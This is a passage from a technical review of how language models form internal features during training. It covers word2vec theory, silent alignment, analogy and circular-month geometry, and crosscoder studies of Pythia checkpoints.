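Karkada and colleagues made two more simplifications. Word2vec has one vector for a word at the centre of a window and another for the same word as a neighbour, but here each word has a single vector $w_i$. They also chose the factors so that $\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij} + \Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j$ has the same value $g$ for all pairs. Completing the square then turns the loss into

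$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{g}{4}\sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j - M^\star_{ij}\big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

If $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ are equal, the target is

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

This is the relative deviation from chance. It is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that occurs three times as often, and −1 for one that occurs a third as often. Near zero it is almost identical to PMI, but for a pair that never occurs, PMI is minus infinity while $M^\star$ is −2, its lowest possible value.

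The eigenvectors of $M^\star$ give the solution. An eigenvector is a pattern with one number per word that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If the $d$ largest eigenvalues aren't negative, the best vectors with $d$ entries reproduce the patterns with those eigenvalues and drop the others.

The theory also gives the time at which each pattern appears. Let $q$ be the variance of the word vectors along one eigenvector, meaning the sum of their squared coordinates in that direction. If the vectors are lined up with the eigenvectors and training takes tiny steps,

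$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q\,(\lambda - q).$$

This is the logistic equation again, with the eigenvalue as both the ceiling and the early growth rate. Starting from a small variance $s^2$, the pattern reaches half its final variance at about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}.$$

### Cat, dog, car and truck

A vocabulary of four words is enough to show the whole process. Suppose "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" each have probability 1/4, so every pair would have probability 0.0625 if the words occurred independently. The table gives the actual probabilities in an invented text, with $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ equal.

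| Pair | Joint probability | $M^\star$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with itself | 0.12 | 0.630 | 0.652 |
| Two words of one category, such as cat and dog | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| Words from different categories, such as cat and car | 0.025 | −0.857 | −0.916 |

The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with vehicles, has an eigenvalue of 0.630 + 0.246 + 2 × 0.857 = 2.59. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which contrasts cat with dog, has an eigenvalue of 0.630 − 0.246 = 0.38, and so does the contrast between car and truck. The remaining pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an eigenvalue of −0.84. Because each word has a single vector, the model can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue, and the vectors shrink to zero in that direction.

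From a starting variance of 0.0001, the model learns the contrast between animals and vehicles at about time 3.9 and the two finer contrasts at about 21.5. At time 10 the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (0.80, 0.05, 0) and (0.80, −0.05, 0), up to a rotation, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. They end at (0.80, 0.44, 0) and (0.80, −0.44, 0), with a similarity of 0.54. The first coordinate is a feature in the report's sense because it is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. The model learned it from training data that didn't label any word as an animal.

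With a starting variance of 0.000001, the times become 5.7 and 33.4, so the model still learns the same contrasts in the same order. The order in the first run would reverse only if the contrast between cat and dog happened to start with about 850 times as much variance as the contrast between animals and vehicles. In random vectors with 200 entries, the starting variances along different patterns typically vary by only about 10%. That could change the order of two patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues, but is unlikely to change the order of others.

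Changing the training text has a much larger effect than changing the random start. If "cat" shared its contexts with "car" and "dog" shared its contexts with "truck", training from the same random vectors would first separate "cat" and "car" from "dog" and "truck". The random start determines only how the final set of vectors is rotated, and therefore which combination of vector entries represents the animal feature.

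This is hard to reconcile with the selection view, because the eigenvalues determine which patterns grow. It fits the building view well, because the vectors move far from their starting values. It also adds to that view by explaining what gradient descent will build.

### Silent alignment

The formula for $\tau$ assumes that the vectors already line up with the eigenvectors, which random vectors don't. But while the vectors are small, their inner products are negligible, and the part of the vectors along each eigenvector grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t/2}$. In the four-word example, each of the four patterns starts with about a quarter of the total variance. By time 2, the vectors mostly line up with the contrast between animals and vehicles, which has over 97% of the variance, but the squared error has fallen by only about 1%.

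Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment in 2022. Karkada and colleagues derived it for their model in the limit of very small random starting parameters, including for vectors that have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Their derivation discards terms that become small in this limit, so it isn't a complete proof, but they conjecture that these terms can be bounded rigorously.

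Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, showed the same effect in a network with two separate weight matrices, which removes one of the simplifications. One matrix starts at zero and the other is random with variance proportional to a small number $\rho$. The directions line up in a time that doesn't depend on $\rho$, while the loss stays at its starting value. Only later does the network learn the patterns, strongest first, with one of strength $x$ learned at about

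$$t = \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2x}.$$

For $\rho = 10^{-8}$, that is 9.2 for a pattern of strength 1 and 18.4 for one of strength 0.5. Martin and colleagues also treat networks that learn a very large number of patterns, where the separate steps merge into a smooth progression from strong patterns to weak ones. The inputs in their theory are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, and they didn't test it on text.

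### The test on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their approximation of it on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and vectors with 200 entries. They also computed vectors directly from $M^\star$ and from PMI, without training. The table gives the percentage of analogy questions answered correctly and the rank correlation with human judgements of word similarity.

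| Method | Analogies | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Karkada and colleagues' approximation, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of $M^\star$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Vectors computed from $M^\star$ without gradient descent do almost as well as word2vec, so the information about gender, tense or capital cities that these questions test must already be in the counts. But the low score for PMI shows that counts alone don't determine which features form. Direct factorization of PMI uses most of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together, because their values are extremely negative. The training loss makes these pairs matter much less, and $M^\star$ reflects this. The result is also evidence against Levy and Goldberg's guess about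 frequent pairs, because the factorization of $M^\star$ gives every pair equal weight.

The theory's predicted growth curves also matched the timing of training with ordinary batches and word2vec's standard, larger starting values, even though the theory assumes tiny steps, the full text at every step and very small starting values. In separate tests on 41 million tokens of other text, simplifying the loss hardly changed the growth curves, while the special choice of $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ made the patterns separate more cleanly than in real word2vec, where they mix slightly.

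Many of the early patterns are easy to recognize. The words closest to word2vec's strongest pattern are names such as Jones, Scott and Gary, which suggests biographies. The second has "government", "council" and "national", and the third has "adjacent", "located" and "road". The eleventh is about war. By the hundredth, no topic is apparent ("il", "northern", "di", "worker", "laid"). The approximation's hundredth pattern is equally obscure ("doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc"). The model learns patterns according to their statistical strength. Strong patterns in an encyclopedia tend to be its main topics, but a pattern need not be meaningful to people.

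### Why analogies work

Topics alone don't explain analogies, which depend on consistent steps, such as the one from "man" to "woman". No term in the loss requires these steps. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain how they arise with a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, two words that agree on attribute $k$ appear together $1+s_k$ times as often as they otherwise would, and two that disagree appear together $1-s_k$ times as often.

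These factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If $\alpha_i^k$ is +1 when word $i$ has attribute $k$ and −1 when it doesn't, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\,\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Giving each word one coordinate per attribute, equal to $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$, reproduces everything except the constant. Suppose $s$ is 0.6 for royal and 0.2 for female. "King" is at (0.83, −0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45). King minus man plus woman gives (0.83, 0.45), which is the position of "queen".

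The logarithm is essential because the plain ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ adds a coordinate for the product of the two attributes, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". In that coordinate, king minus man plus woman gives −3 instead of queen's +1. On Wikipedia, vectors based on the logarithm did better at analogies than vectors based on the plain ratio, as this account predicts. $M^\star$ works because it stays close to the logarithm for all but very rare pairs.

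Earlier work found that word2vec still learns analogies, such as the step from "king" to "queen", when researchers remove every sentence that mentions both words of a pair. Korchinski and colleagues repeated this on their Wikipedia co-occurrence table by blanking the entries for the pairs in one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. In their model, a vocabulary with eight attributes has 256 words and 65,536 table entries, and only 256 of those entries link words that differ in sex alone. The other entries still contain the information, because "king" and "queen" differ in how often they appear near thousands of other words.

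The model assumes that attributes are independent and that each word has one list of them, which is false for a word like "bank". Moderate noise and the removal of most of the vocabulary did little harm in simulations, so the assumptions don't have to hold exactly. Real steps are also less tidy than the model's. In their word2vec theory, Karkada and colleagues found that the average step between pairs such as "went" and "going" combines a handful of eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time. As the model learns more eigenvectors, the shared step first becomes clearer and then noisier. Analogy scores can still stay high because the vectors of other words also move further apart.

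### Why months form a circle

Several language models arrange the weekdays in a circle, which yes-or-no attributes can't explain. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such shapes to a symmetry in how often words appear together. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

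The four seasons illustrate why this produces a circle. Suppose $M^\star$ is 0.6 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.5 for opposite ones. The two strongest patterns over winter, spring, summer and autumn are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Both have an eigenvalue of 1.1, so the model learns them at about the same time, and the four seasons end up at equal distances around a circle. With twelve months, the strongest patterns are a sine wave and a cosine wave that each complete one cycle per year. Weaker waves with higher frequencies add ripples to the circle.

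Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that they form an open, curved line. For places, it predicts that the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The slowly varying patterns also explain why a linear probe can read a year or a location from only a few directions.

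In a test like the one for analogies, the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words. Vectors with 1,000 entries still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because of its other meaning.) Words tied to a season, such as "ski" and "beach", still carry information about the calendar. The researchers could recover the order of the months from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from number words such as "one" and "seven".

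The match with large language models is weaker evidence than the match with word vectors. A large model could learn the same calendar symmetry from whole sentences, and the removal experiment changed a table of counts, not the training text of a large model. The experiment does show that word-pair counts are enough for a model to form a circle of months.

### From word pairs to contexts

A table of word pairs leaves out most of what a language model learns from. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same pairs of words. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend the theory with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the whole text so far. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average.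 If 8 words in a 1,000-word vocabulary follow a context, the average is 0.008, so the entries become 0.992 and −0.008.

Frequencies do not matter in the theory because it describes training that continues almost indefinitely. Such training keeps lowering the probability of words that never follow a context towards zero, so their scores keep falling relative to those of words that do. This growing gap depends only on which words can follow which contexts. Zhao and others had earlier shown that the strongest patterns in a closely related table determine the directions of the word and context vectors.

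Zhao and Thrampoulidis used sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …". The strongest pattern in the table separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer of width 128 learned these distinctions in the expected order. It had separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, appeared between the 40th and 200th passes.

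The theory suggests how next-word prediction could produce a meaning-level feature. "The shop shut for good, so we had to find" and "our local store went out of business, so we had to find" are worded differently, but much the same words can follow them. Their columns and context vectors would therefore be similar.

The patterns were harder to interpret in more natural text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables from children's stories and Wikipedia articles, with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts, and most individual patterns had no clear meaning. When they grouped words by whether each was positive or negative on each of the top five to seven patterns, they found clear groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. These groups are mostly grammatical, which the researchers attribute to the short contexts and small samples. They also found interpretable groups in GPT-2,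 but they analysed the model's trained vectors because the table would have been too large, so this result doesn't test whether the table predicts the groups.

The extension also needs strong assumptions. It requires vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, but those in real language models are usually far shorter. The proof that strong patterns come first uses squared error instead of the usual loss. Most importantly, the theory gives every context its own freely adjustable vector. A real transformer has to compute that vector from the words, using the same parameters for every context, including contexts it has never seen. Long contexts hardly ever occur twice, so most columns of a realistic table would contain a single 1. The similarity between the two sentences about the shop would be nearly invisible in the table, and the model would have to learn it by relating each sentence to many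 others.

Language models also have much larger tables to learn. A table of pairs for 10,000 words has 100 million entries, while a table of all sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about $10^{47}$. In their 2025 paper on word2vec, Karkada and colleagues conjecture that language models can still learn because almost all of these entries are empty, and that a full theory would have to describe how models learn such sparse tables.

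Word2vec gives "May" a single vector for both the month and the verb. In a large language model, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle formed by the months becomes more regular from layer to layer. Theories based on word-pair counts explain why the months form a circle, but the model has to use the surrounding words to move "May" to its place on that circle, and no current theory derives this computation from the statistics of text.

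## What saved checkpoints of language models show

The theories so far describe small or simplified networks. Saved checkpoints let researchers test the three views' different predictions on real language models. If training selects from what the random parameters contain, a trained model's features should already exist at step 0, weaker but pointing in roughly the same directions. Models with different random seeds should also end up with partly different features. If training builds features, most of them should be missing at step 0 and appear later. The third view, which is compatible with the second, is that the statistics of text determine which features a model learns. In that case, features should appear in an order set by the text, with common and simple patterns first, and the seed should make little difference.

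Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens.

### Weights and induction heads

The weights themselves are the simplest thing to track. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how their distribution changes in Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The weights start out normally distributed. Within the first few thousand steps, the feed-forward weights develop heavier tails, meaning they include more very large values than a normal distribution would. The query, key and value weights change at around step 20,000, while the attention output weights stay roughly normal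 throughout.

Heavy tails can appear only if some weights move far from their starting values, so these models don't fit the lazy regime, though Conjecture drew this contrast cautiously. A histogram of weights doesn't show what the weights compute, so it can't show whether training built any features.

Researchers also looked for a more specific event, the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Okafor" followed "Ms" earlier in a text, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models.

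We should expect an abrupt start when two parts are useless without each other, as in the $u \cdot v$ network. But an abrupt start doesn't rule out selection, because random attention layers can do similar matching once the embeddings are trained. Testing the three views requires a method that tracks thousands of features at once.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

The obstacle is recognizing the same feature at two checkpoints. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to follow features through training. If $a_t(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$ for a position $x$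 in some text, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\, a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = D_t\, f(x) + c_t.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. All checkpoints share the strengths $f(x)$, so a given feature responds to the same texts at every checkpoint. But each checkpoint has its own matrix $D_t$, so the feature's direction and length can change between checkpoints.

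Fitting minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on every contribution that a feature makes:

$$\sum_t \|a_t(x) - \hat a_t(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|D_{t,i}\|\big),$$

where $D_{t,i}$ is feature $i$'s vector at checkpoint $t$ and $\Omega$ grows with the size of the contribution. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on a text about kittens and its vector at the last checkpoint is (0.6, 0.8). It then adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. If the step-0 activations on kitten texts have nothing in common, a vector there would only add error and incur a penalty, so fitting shrinks it towards zero. The length of a feature's vector therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

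Ge and colleagues checked this measure by fitting linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a given feature was active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the feature's vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### Most features start to form around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied the method to middle layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints. Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features exist at step 0, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the way through training, and peak at various later times.

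Most emergent features last. In the smaller model, the typical emergent feature was present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so it stayed for nearly all the rest of training.

The initial features fade, and most of the features that replace them have no visible counterpart at step 0, which goes against a simple version of the selection view. The exception is the first two layers of the smaller model, where most features existed from the start.

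The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when there are hardly any emergent features. During this time, the models learn how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Their loss comes close to the lowest possible for a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. The models can learn both through the direct route from the embedding to the unembedding, so neither requires a new feature in the middle of the network. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

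Features in both phases come from statistical patterns in text, although the phases' names could suggest otherwise for the later ones. The later features depend on more of the context. The two phases are therefore consistent with the view that word statistics determine which features form, and simple patterns come first, as that view predicts.

The features also take up different amounts of the activation space in the two phases. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as one full dimension if its direction didn't overlap with any other feature's, and two features with the same direction as half a dimension each. The total fell at first and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the model compressing its initialization features to make room for new ones.

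#### Simple features before complex ones

In the larger model, the first emergent features to appear were those that respond to the previous token, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, and features that stay active throughout one kind of text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. To test the order more broadly, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from the smaller model. Complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

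These induction features appear much later than the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described, which formed 1–2% of the way through training, or at about steps 1,400 to 2,900 on Pythia's schedule. The crosscoder may explain part of the gap. In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues found several features for long repeated passages, each active only during its own stretch of training. At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one of them was active. So the model may have had a feature of this kind from early on, while the crosscoder repeatedly counted it as a new feature.

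#### Removing features

Ge and colleagues also ran interventions on the smaller model to test whether it uses the features, which the length of a feature's vector doesn't show. One test used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". They ranked the features by their effect, estimated from gradients, and then removed either the top ones or everything else. Removing a few tens of the top features was enough to destroy the model's preference for the correct verb, and keeping only a few tens was enough to preserve it. Removing random features had far less effect.

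The important features changed during training. Features for plural nouns came first, then one that marks phrases such as "near the desk", then two that mark where such phrases end. Each of these last three was the largest contributor at a different point. This looks more like the model replacing parts of a mechanism than strengthening an existing one.

The results were weaker for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Removing the top features badly damaged performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to restore it.

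### From token detectors to word groups

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured directly when features start to matter for a task. They compared a few checkpoints at a time, chosen because accuracy or activations changed sharply between them. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens are at about steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

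For each feature they estimated what would happen if its strength were zero. Let $\mathrm{IE}_c$ be the resulting change at checkpoint $c$ in the gap between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right verbs. Their measure, relative indirect effect, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

The table gives these shares for some of the features that Bayazit and colleagues found and labelled.

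| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
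| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relies on detectors for particular words and word pieces. Later it relies more on features for whole groups of words, and new ones keep appearing after accuracy has levelled off. The change isn't complete, since the feature for "woman" still has a third of its total effect at the last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in OLMo, another open model, whose training they tracked up to 3 trillion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM, detectors shared across languages replaced some of those for single languages.

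The labels depend partly on judgement, because the researchers wrote them, though without seeing the RelIE values. Most of the groups are also grammatical categories, as expected from a test of verb agreement, so the results show that features become more abstract but not that they come to represent the meaning of a text.

To check the gradient estimates, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top ten features for each task one at a time. The actual effects had an average rank correlation with RelIE of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. A measure based only on vector lengths did worse, at 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. For one agreement task, it reached only 0.32 between Pythia's two earliest checkpoints. This is a reason for caution about Ge and colleagues' timeline, which relies on vector lengths, including in the earliest part of training.

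### The input and output tables

A transformer's input embeddings are the part of it most similar to word2vec's vectors, so the view that word statistics determine which features a model learns makes its clearest predictions about them. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked these embeddings across 153 checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 186 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At each checkpoint, they correlated the distances between pairs of word embeddings with other information about the words, such as human ratings of word similarity.

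In Pythia, the correlation between the embeddings and one set of ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The correlations with part of speech and with verb classes also peaked early, then declined somewhat. The embeddings kept moving after that, and the pairs of words that moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

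Pythia's embeddings also capture relatedness ("car" and "road") less well than vectors based on word-pair counts do, though they capture similarity ("car" and "truck") about as well. Distances between Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with ratings for pairs chosen to test similarity and at 0.21 for pairs chosen to test relatedness. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on counts of nearby words, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. A model that predicts the next word seems to group words that can replace each other rather than words that share a topic. This fits Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table of words and contexts better than it fits a table of word pairs.

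Trained models keep some trace of their random start. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. After training, the distances among the top 100 words were unrelated to their random starting distances, but most of the other groups kept some correlation with theirs. Random distances carry no information about language, so this trace is probably noise that training never fully removed. More of it remains in less common words because they get fewer error signals. It isn't an example of useful structure surviving from the start, which the selection view requires.

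#### The output table lags behind

The unembedding also changes early. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding's parameters instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. At the start of training, a probe on the smallest model's unembedding could not tell which tokens belonged to categories such as animals. By step 1,000, it could do so for all 35 categories tested.

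For a while, the model's activations contain information that the output table doesn't yet convert into correct predictions. By step 512, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the largest model's final activations on simple agreement sentences, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. In a smaller Pythia model at step 1,000, "is" scores higher than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but "are" scores higher when the same activation is combined with the output table from the end of training.

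Across such sentences, using the final table raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. When He and colleagues rotated the final table to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. Rotation preserves the relations between words in the table, so the improvement must have come from how the table as a whole was oriented relative to the activations.

These results make the dates that Bayazit and colleagues give harder to interpret. RelIE measures effects on the output, so a feature that already exists at 1 billion tokens (about step 500) can still have a small share because the output table can't use it yet.

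### The same tools on untrained models

Ge and colleagues' initialization features raise the question of what a sparse autoencoder finds in an untrained model. In the main control, Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomized Pythia models and found that automatic descriptions often fitted the features of both about equally well. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge which marked tokens the feature actually responded to. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the model at step 0 and for versions with redrawn random weights. In the smallest model, though, the random versions scored lower.

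Scores fell close to chance only when each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. So the method needs each token to keep the same embedding, but it doesn't need the model to have learned anything.

A short calculation helps explain this. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, $x = \sum_i f_i v_i$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. Then

$$Wx = \sum_i f_i\,(W v_i).$$

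The features keep their strengths and change only in direction, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that the random layer merely passed on. This isn't exact for real layers, which also contain non-linear functions. In small tests, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

The number of interpretable features at a checkpoint is a poor measure of what the model has learned, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and much of a random model's dictionary can consist of features with good descriptions. The features that Ge and colleagues found at initialization give the selection view little support, because they carry information about tokens, like the features that Heap and colleagues found in random models.

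### What a crosscoder can miss or impose

An emergent feature could still have started out weak, like the product in the $u \cdot v$ network. A crosscoder would not detect it at that stage because its penalty removes small contributions.

Ge and colleagues report that feature vectors from before step 1,000 are nearly at right angles to those from after it, whereas amplification would leave them pointing the same way. But they measured this for emergent features, whose early vectors are close to zero and may point in arbitrary directions, so the result may not count against amplification.

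The probes that He and colleagues used give better evidence because they don't depend on a sparse dictionary. Sentences with the same noun never appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed only by using something that plural nouns have in common. In several sets of agreement sentences, the probe was near chance on the untrained model, then became accurate before the model's own outputs did. A common direction for plural subjects was therefore either missing from the random model or too faint to find. This evidence is about grammar, and none of these studies includes the same test for a feature that tracks the meaning of a text.

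A crosscoder can also make a feature seem to form earlier than it did. It computes each feature's strength from all the checkpoints together, so the trained models' activations affect when a feature counts as active at step 0. Most texts about kittens contain the token "kitten", so even a random model's activations on them have something in common. The crosscoder may then give a feature for kittens a vector at step 0, although the random model represents only the token.

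Shared strengths cause a different problem when a feature gradually changes which texts it responds to. The crosscoder may split it into several features that begin and end abruptly, as it did with the features for repeated passages. Larger dictionaries produced more of these pieces. Ge and colleagues say this is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often, but a sudden start in a crosscoder's timeline doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden change in the model.

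The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. Eleven of Ge and colleagues' 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so about a third of the activations to be reconstructed come from the first 0.7% of training. They also have no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the turning point could be somewhat earlier than they report. In He and colleagues' crosscoder for the output table of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The share of features that count as left over from the start therefore depends partly on which checkpoints the researchers include.

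The crosscoder's dictionary leaves out some of what a model computes. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats after 1 billion training tokens and by 0.54 nats after 286 billion. The larger increase corresponds to a drop of about 40% in the correct token's typical probability. The reconstruction is worst for the trained model, where we would most expect complex features.

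### Different seeds, similar timelines

Comparing models trained from different seeds is the best way to test how much the random start matters. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. These runs also differ in the order of the training text, so any similarity between them exists despite differences in both the random start and the text order.

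Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to two of the extra runs with 160 million parameters. Initialization features followed the same course in both, and emergent features again began to rise around step 1,000. In each run, a small set of features again had a large effect on verb agreement. A GPT-2 model trained by researchers at Stanford also began to develop emergent features around step 1,000, although its initialization features peaked later.

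This result fits the view that the text determines the timeline, and it is hard to explain if each model's features depend on accidents in its random starting parameters. But Ge and colleagues compared only the timelines. They fitted a separate crosscoder to each run and didn't match individual features across runs, so two models could follow the same timeline and still differ in many of the features they learn.

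The Pythia runs may also agree because they share a training recipe. Pythia's learning rate rises gradually until step 1,430, close to the turning point for both the activations and the output table. He and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects the output table by training small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up period didn't change when the table's features typically peaked, but changing the table's own learning rate did. They typically peaked at step 64 with the normal rate, step 128 with a quarter of it and step 32 with four times it. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The researchers trained each model only once and changed only the output table's rate, so the results may not carry over to features inside the network.

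The text could still determine the order in which features appear, even if the learning rate affects when they appear. For their approximation of word2vec, Karkada and colleagues can calculate that order from word counts before training starts. The checkpoint studies find a similar progression from common and simple patterns to complex ones, but they describe it after training and don't predict it from the text. Part of the order may also come from the network itself, since an induction head can't work until another head records the previous token.

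## Why next-word prediction trains features the next word does not need

When a model processes "Ms Okafor", it stores a record at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Ms". This record does little to help predict the next word. It becomes useful only when "Ms" appears again and an induction head uses the record to predict "Okafor". Yet the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the next token. Much of the dispute about meaning depends on why such features form, because a model that kept only what the next word requires would have little use for a representation of what a whole text describes.

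### What the loss rewards

Training adds up the loss over all positions, so information that is useless for predicting the next word can still lower the loss at later positions. For example, suppose a sequence is made of groups of three bits, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit does not help predict the second, but the model can predict the third only if it can still use the first.

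Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on this process. An observer who doesn't know where the groups begin has to infer it from the bits so far, and can reach 36 distinct belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the process. Many of these belief states give the same best prediction for the next bit, but the model still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-bit predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The researchers could read the belief states only from all the layers together, not from the final layer alone, as we'd expect if the model drops distinctions irrelevant to the next token before it produces its output.

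A network that carries only a single state forward needs this kind of storage to make the best possible predictions. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so in principle it could work out information only when it needs it. Shai and colleagues accept that the argument is less clear for transformers. The processes they studied were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

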